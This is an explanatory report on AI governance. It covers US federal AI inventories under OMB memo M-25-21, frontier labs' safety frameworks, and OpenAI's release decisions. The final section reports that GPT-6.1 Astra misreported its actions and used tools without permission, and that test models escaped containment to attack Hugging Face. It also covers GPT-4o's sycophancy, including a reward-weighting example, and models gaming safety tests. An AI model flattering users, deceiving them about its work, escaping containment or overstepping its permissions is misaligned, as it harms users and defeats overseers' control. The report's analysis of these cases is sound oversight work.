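Most US federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2024 file with 2,133 entries, which would make the increase 69 percent.

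### What M-25-21 requires

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety.

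An agency must test such a system before using it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, collect feedback, and let affected people appeal where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices or stop using the system. Unlike New York's law, M-25-21 can therefore end a deployment. But each agency judges for itself whether a system performs well enough, and its chief AI officer both oversees compliance and is responsible for promoting adoption.

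Agencies can also lawfully avoid the practices. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. An agency can decide that a use is not high-impact, but an official must document the reasons if the use is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, such as medical diagnosis.

### Approvals went with deployment, safeguards with less of it

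dos Santos and Mosconi (2026), in *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, analyzed 1,757 entries in the federal inventory, along with a catalog of attacks on AI systems and a database of AI incidents. For a majority of the entries, agencies reported that an internal review had approved the system. They reported substantive safeguards for only a small fraction. dos Santos and Mosconi call this "governance theater" and interpret it as decoupling.

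The researchers also examined which systems reached operation. The best predictor was an agency's ability to implement the system. Approvals were associated with more deployment and safeguards with less, but only when the researchers separated the two. They call this a suppression effect, because a combined measure hides both relationships.

In a hypothetical example, agencies put into operation 40 percent of systems with neither approval nor safeguards, 60 percent of those with approval alone, 20 percent of those with safeguards alone, and 40 percent of those with both. If as many systems have only approval as have only safeguards, 40 percent will be in operation at every level of a score that counts the two together, and governance would seem to make no difference.

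The result is consistent with safety theater, since an agency in a hurry would get the approvals it needs and skip the work that slows it down. But an effective process would also produce this result, because testing finds faults and good safeguards should keep some systems out of use. Timing could explain the approvals, since an agency normally needs a security approval before it can switch a system on. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations or show anyone's motive.

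The small share with safeguards also has a partial explanation in the questionnaire. The 1,757 entries match the total for 2024, when only uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety had to answer the questions on risk management. Vota (2026), in *USA*, a blog post, puts their number at 227. Even if all of them had every safeguard, the share across the whole inventory would be only

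227 / 1,757 ≈ 13 percent

The total includes planned and retired uses as well, so not all of the 1,757 were deployments in the ordinary sense.

Blank answers are a further problem because they may reflect an agency's record-keeping more than its safeguards. Das and colleagues matched 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and compared agencies' answers to four questions that were required for those uses in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the answers that newly appeared, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. In 2024 the VA described in detail the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including race, sex and age. In 2025 it left those fields blank, although nothing indicates that the system had changed.

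The inventory is better evidence of what agencies say they want. In a keyword search of 2,821 answers about benefits, Das and colleagues found that 44.7 percent mentioned efficiency, 6.1 percent safety or security, and 0.5 percent equity or fairness. Saving labor can conflict with human oversight because oversight takes labor. An Agriculture Department IT official said that staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

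### Why risk tiers did not help

dos Santos and Mosconi found that sorting systems by risk did not lead to deeper governance. This is harder to blame on the questionnaire, because agencies did have to report safeguards for the riskier uses. The 2025 inventory points the same way. Only 18 percent of deployed high-impact uses had established training for operators, and for 45 percent the agency left the question about potential impacts blank.

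Some agencies filled in the fields without giving any evidence. For many of its systems, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the "case owner relied on DOJ AI governance practices". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote that it would identify the potential impacts of a résumé screening tool during the impact assessment, but the tool was already in use, and M-25-21 requires that assessment before deployment.

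Agencies also choose each use's tier themselves, and a lower tier means less work. Of 272 matched uses that agencies had flagged for risk in 2024, 44 were outside the high-impact tier a year later. Only 13 of 1,045 unflagged uses moved into it. OMB had merged two categories into one, but in both years the test was whether the output was a principal basis for a consequential decision.

Agencies changed 28 of those 44 uses to "not high-impact". The inventory required no explanation for that label, and agencies gave none for 18 of the 28. They changed the other 16 to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which did require an explanation. For all 32 of its entries with that label, the Justice Department gave the same one-sentence explanation, which restated the definition. The department's Bureau of Prisons classified PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, as not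 high-impact, while its Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact.

Some of the downgrades may be correct, since agencies could have been overcautious in 2024. But "principal basis" is as open to argument as "substantially assist" is in New York. A score can determine which cases staff examine without being the official basis for any decision, much as nH Predict could influence which patients' cases reached UnitedHealth's doctors. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably is not high-impact.

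The Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues that giving agencies this much discretion makes consistent implementation harder. It suggests that the administration may have given them that discretion to speed up adoption.

### The April 2026 deadline

The trade outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table shows some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

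| Agency | Position shortly after April 3, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and independent review as incomplete |
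| Energy | Relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no update |

The VA's update accounts for most of the blanks in the 2025 inventory. Das and colleagues counted 102 deployed high-impact uses with no answer about potential impacts. Of these, 94 belonged to the VA, the same number it later completed or moved. The VA may have done the work earlier and recorded it late, or done it only as the deadline approached.

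Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a document search tool that the department had classified as not high-impact anyway. For each waiver, the chief AI officer must assess the risk in writing, notify OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year. An agency that instead relabels a system as not high-impact avoids most of these steps, and the public doesn't learn which safeguard was missing.

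DHS updated its inventory in late July, almost four months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), it completed most of the missing safeguard fields but removed others:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without explanation and erased the safeguards it had previously reported.
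- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate tool back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices. The tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE disclosed that it had used a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

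ICE also retired a résumé screening tool and the Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond. It gave no reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped. If ICE instead dropped the tools because they could not meet the requirements, the rule changed ICE's decision.

### Testing a system the vendor controls

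dos Santos and Mosconi identify limited access to vendors' systems as a structural cause of weak governance. If a contract gives an agency little right to inspect or control a system, the agency's staff cannot evaluate it properly, however carefully they follow the procedure. Many systems could have this problem. In the 2025 inventory, agencies attributed 37 percent of systems to vendors or contractors alone and another 26 percent to a combination of outside and in-house work.

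Under M-25-21, an agency without access to the code, model or data may instead test a system by querying it and observing its outputs, or by giving test data to the vendor and obtaining the results. An agency that knows the right answers for 1,000 past cases can query the system and count how many it gets wrong. But the agency may not be able to tell whether the vendor trained the system on those cases, or why the system fails on some of them.

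Sending the data to the vendor is a weaker test, because the company then evaluates its own product and can keep the test data. M-25-21 warns agencies to make sure that vendors do not train their systems on such data. DHS had already relied on vendors' self-assessments to approve commercial generative AI tools, with little validation of its own, according to Biometric Update's account of an audit by the department's inspector general.

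Outsiders can now see less of this problem. The 2024 inventory asked whether the agency had access to a system's code, but OMB dropped the question in 2025. OMB also moved common commercial AI tasks, such as summarizing reports, to a separate file. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the file does not cover the data or oversight for any particular use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires individual entries for high-impact uses of commercial products.

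### What auditors found when they checked

Agencies write their own entries, so independent checks are valuable. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it reviewed, according to Das and colleagues. In a separate review, GAO recommended that DHS start verifying the accuracy of its submissions. The DHS inspector general later found that the department's reporting lacked evidence of compliance with federal standards, Biometric Update reported.

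The Small Business Administration (SBA) is the clearest case of an agency whose AI inventory did not match its practice. It used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud from at least 2021, according to FedScoop, but published no inventory for 2021 through 2024. Its first inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses, MeriTalk reported.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January 2026. In September, the SBA's inspector general found that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the agency's AI inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to the advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

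OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The managers could argue that a flag only starts an investigation and is not a principal basis for any decision. As a pilot, the system might also have qualified for an exemption from the minimum practices. Neither argument justifies leaving the system out, because agencies must list pilots whatever their risk. The inspector general also found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The agency accepted all six recommendations.

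## Frontier developers' safety frameworks: what the promises bind them to

Federal agencies decide which of their systems are high-impact using a definition that OMB wrote, but frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also write the definitions. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which risks it tests its models for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an analysis from the research organization GovAI. At a summit in Seoul the next year, other companies promised to publish their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that kept the promise and six that did not.

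### From a threshold to a decision

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with a basic science education build a biological weapon. The developer tests whether the model has this ability. If it does, the framework calls for safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead with training or release.

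*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. Safety frameworks are supposed to make developers respond to test results in this way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The worry is that models able to do this research could speed up progress so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed or soon will, automated research plausibly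 explains much of the change, and further acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of

3 × 3 = 9

Progress at double speed would then mean a factor of 9² = 81 in a year. In July Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross this threshold if it only keeps progress steady. If growth would have slowed from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3 without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 9, AI would be responsible for half of that year's progress on a logarithmic scale without crossing the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate gives little reason to expect it.

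The policy then separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work and search the logs for threats, assess its models' behavior, and publish the findings with an outside review. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that no user, thief or employee could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own. Making that argument would probably require security strong enough to keep governments from stealing the weights. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone, so its own plan for this threshold specifies work and reports but no level of safety that a model must reach before release.

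Anthropic's commitment on simpler chemical and biological weapons is firmer. It promises to keep its existing protections or replace them with better ones, and it expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report.

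### Scoring conduct and scoring documents

Before most of these frameworks existed, AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them, using only documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

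The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did best at helping people recognize AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent. That average includes full marks for companies that made no such models, but the eight that did still averaged 84 percent.

The worst area was protecting model weights. The abstract gives the average as 17 percent and the results section as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the other details. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the remaining five met at most two each, and the average cannot exceed

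(5 × 2) / (16 × 3) ≈ 20.8 percent

A zero means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, which is different from finding poor security. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and several of the 16 largely do not develop models. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

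All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, for example by making safety assessments part of the pre-launch process. Of the study's indicators, this one comes closest to measuring whether a safety process can affect a decision. But the study does not establish what any company would have done without the commitments.

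Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI instead scored the text of each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". The median framework scored 18 percent. A framework that combined the highest-scoring provisions from the twelve for each criterion would score 54 percent.

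| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | not scored |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | not scored |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | not scored |
| Naver | 10% | not scored |
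| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two studies use different standards, so the large gap between the columns does not mean that companies behave better than they promise. SaferAI set a deliberately demanding standard, and it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI's score for Anthropic applies to the May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

The frameworks did best on procedures for deciding whether to proceed, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent. They did much worse on stating how much risk is acceptable, where every company scored below 25 percent. Many thresholds use terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. Most frameworks therefore describe how the company will decide, but not what would oblige it to decide against a release.

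A low score for a safety framework is not evidence of unsafe conduct, since a company may do more than it writes down. A company may also do less, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. Rankings also depend on what researchers count. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, but AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

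### Who checks

According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. The report also warns that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them. A developer could therefore follow its framework exactly and still miss a dangerous ability.

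Outside checks could find such failures, but companies promise few such checks in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 25 percent for having outsiders verify that its safeguards against theft or misuse are sufficient. All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it cannot detect whether Anthropic is following its procedures without achieving their purpose. Anthropic must get an outside opinion on its risk assessment only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The company and its oversight bodies judge whether both conditions apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review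 at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards, or avoid triggering them, because of what its rivals do. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0 of its framework, Stelling and colleagues found. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a model that adds nothing to what others already offer does not reach it.

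The argument for these clauses is strongest for misuse, because refusing to help someone build a weapon does little good if a rival's model will readily help them. The argument is weaker for models that might cause harm on their own initiative, because each one adds a separate danger.

Relative standards can also decline without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose every developer accepts a new model if it raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points above the riskiest model already available. If rivals take turns releasing models at that limit, the risk after n releases is

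starting risk + 0.1 × n percentage points

Ten releases add a full percentage point, even though every company has kept its promise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has pointed out that fixed thresholds create the opposite problem by putting careful companies at a disadvantage when others ignore them.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. The company had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that language and turned its more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the industry.

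Anthropic's stated reason in the current version is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

This reason alone does not explain the change, because the old exception already covered a rival that went ahead without safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, before the revision Anthropic started from strict safeguards that it could relax if others did not match them, and now it starts from weaker ones that it strengthens if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It promises to delay a highly capable model in those two situations. The promise does not cover a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where the pressure to cut corners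 is greatest, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic had another reason. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The old policy had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The incentive mattered on February 10, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy no longer contained that threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

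In exchange for the weaker promises, the company committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. The reports must explain why the company considers the remaining risks justified, and they cover some models it uses only internally.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that under the change Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. He asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic won't. Williams and Freund also fear that others will use the revision as an excuse, and they think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still came to view it more favorably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

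If they are right, the old promise already differed from what Anthropic would have done. The company narrowed the gap by promising less, which makes its policy more accurate without making its models safer. The new reports could still improve safety if they give employees, regulators or the public grounds to object.

### Ceremony, or a commitment that grows stricter

One can read the frameworks as ceremonial compliance, in which companies publish thresholds and tests but keep the freedom to do what they would have done anyway. Some revisions fit this reading. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left them out. Google DeepMind had a threshold that gave doubled research speed as an example, and replaced it with the phrase "substantially accelerating from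 historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, though they say some may reflect learning. Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks could make vague wording more attractive. They would also let companies write the standard by which regulators judge them, as Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity predicts.

Frameworks might instead be early commitments that gradually become stricter, as Haack and colleagues thought was happening with banks that adopted the Equator Principles. Anthropic's record since February gives this reading some support. In April it gave the trust its powers over outside reviews. In October, almost three months early, it met a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as its bug bounty participants, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. But in July, citing the need to protect sensitive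 information, it changed its promise to share unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by loosening the rule.

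The best recent evidence that safety can affect a developer's schedule is Anthropic's announcement of November 30, 2026. The company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

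The pause is weaker evidence that the framework binds the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, presents the company's own steps as voluntary. Two days later Anthropic still listed the July policy as current, so it had not turned the pause into a rule. The pause may not have hurt the company with investors either, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news. Markets can reward an announcement whether or not the company acts on it, as Westphal and Zajac found with executive incentive plans.

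A clearer test would come if a model crossed a published threshold while a competitor was ahead. If the developer accepted the competitive disadvantage and held the model back until its safeguards met a standard it had already written, the framework would have changed its decision. If the developer instead raised the threshold, or its executives concluded on thin evidence that the model had not crossed it, the framework would have been ceremonial when it was most needed.

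Researchers could also compare the date of each revision with the developer's test results. A company that revises its rules because it is learning should tighten some and loosen others regardless of how close its latest model is to a threshold, while one protecting a release schedule should loosen a rule mainly when a model is about to trigger it. Anthropic's removal of its research threshold two weeks after a close call fits the second pattern, but one revision cannot establish it. Researchers would need dated test results and policy drafts from several developers, which the frameworks do not require them to publish.

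## OpenAI's release decisions, 2024 to 2026

Developers write their safety frameworks in advance, so a framework can't show what a company does when a warning conflicts with a launch date. OpenAI has faced that conflict repeatedly. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after a week of safety tests, and released an update to it in April 2025 although some of its testers were uneasy. In 2026 it kept its tests of new models on schedule despite a warning from two employees. That September, it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results.

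### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already set. Unnamed people told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests agreed that the timing was tight but said a week had been enough. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

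The launch party is weak evidence, since companies plan events before they finish products. The single week of testing is stronger evidence, because staff who found a worrying result would have had little time to investigate it before the launch. But OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk, which its safety framework allowed it to release, so nobody can say whether a higher rating would have delayed the launch.

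In May 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. One of the team's two leaders left and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The brief lists later signs of the same priorities. In February 2025 OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool before publishing the safety report, though a late report does not prove that the testing was late. In April the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing itself.

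### The update that users liked

The decision to update GPT-4o in April 2025 is better documented because OpenAI published its own account. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one case that Georgetown Law cites, ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, recognized the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

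OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen:

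reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user approval

Here w is the weight on approval, and 1 − w is the weight on the main signal. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9 (invented figures). With w at 0.1, the frank answer totals 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63, so training favors frankness. With w at 0.4, the totals are 0.64 and 0.72, so training favors flattery. The flattering answer has the higher total once w passes about 0.29, although the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

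Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and personality, along with safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. In-house experts also tried the model in conversation. In an A/B test, the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive reactions from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

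The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly measured what the training had just rewarded. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. A model that has learned to earn approval should score well on these measures whether or not its answers are good for people.

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose the new behavior pleases 999 users in 1,000 and dangerously misleads one. A test on 10,000 users would include about ten at risk, and some of them might still click thumbs-up. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, about 500,000 would be at risk. The experts could notice a problem that didn't show up in the ratings, but OpenAI had no formal rule that let their impressions block a launch.

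OpenAI has a fair defense. Its tests looked good, and the expert testers' complaints were vague. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. It would help to know how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they found something odd about most updates, a company that always followed their instincts would release very little.

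This defense doesn't explain why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behavior prohibited sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to public datasets for measuring the problem, so a test was feasible. But a bad score might not have stopped the update, because at the time OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

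It is less clear that an organizational motive drove the decision. Popular answers are good for business, but pleasing users is also a reasonable aim for a product, and OpenAI's account mentions no deadline. The company had little reason to invent a mistake, so its admission is credible. Its explanation that the tests missed the problem calls for more caution, because admitting haste would have been more embarrassing. In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had approved the update and what OpenAI had known about the risk.

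OpenAI promised to let concerns about model behavior, including deception, block later launches even when user ratings looked good. Georgetown Law noted that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made the corrections it promised.

### A warning about the tests of 2026

In 2026 the release schedule affected how OpenAI tested its models. Two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures, according to Business Standard's (2026) copy of the story. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models escaped their test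 environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations.

The executives replied to the employees, although the headline says that OpenAI ignored them. The warning therefore reached people with the power to act, and they gave the release date as their reason for going ahead. Of OpenAI's four decisions, this one comes closest to a documented override. However, a few messages can't establish everything the executives knew. Other staff may have told them that the monitoring was adequate, or they may have thought that the extra measures would achieve little. According to an AI-generated summary of the article in The Straits Times, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

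The Times also spoke to independent security researchers who had found flaws that exposed OpenAI employees' internal communications. They said the company at first disregarded their reports. Their account supports the claim that OpenAI gave security too little priority, but it doesn't show that a release date was the reason.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report, according to which staff received more warnings as the tests went on. Around the end of May, an internal team saw AI agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The company wrote that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

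These details complicate the employees' warning. OpenAI's monitoring detected trouble before the breach, so poor monitoring can't fully explain it. The staff who received the alert also had to recognize its importance and stop a test that the company wanted to finish. They may have misread an unfamiliar signal in good faith, or the schedule may have made them reluctant to interrupt the test. OpenAI's report supports the first explanation, but the company had reason to word it carefully, having published it two days after news of a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

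The breach also occurred before the models' release, so a safety review that only decides whether to launch would have come too late to prevent it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that start during research with contained test environments. It also listed alignment tests and close monitoring for models the company uses internally.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

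OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, after The Wall Street Journal broke the news (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

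The cancellation suggests that OpenAI's safety process can change a decision. The harder problem is to explain why it changed this one.

| Decision | Warning from staff | Test results at the time | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Too little time for testing | Medium risk, acceptable under its framework | Launched on the planned date |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Behavior "felt" slightly off | Generally good; users liked it | Launched, then withdrew it |
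| Tests of new models, 2026 | Inadequate monitoring | No failing result reported when the employees wrote | Kept the tests on schedule |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety concerns during internal testing | Worse than its predecessor on deception and unauthorized action | Canceled the release |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the four for which executives are known to have had bad test results when they decided. A measured decline is harder to dismiss than an uneasy feeling or a complaint about procedure. This supports the simple explanation that OpenAI acts when it has a clear reason to from its tests.

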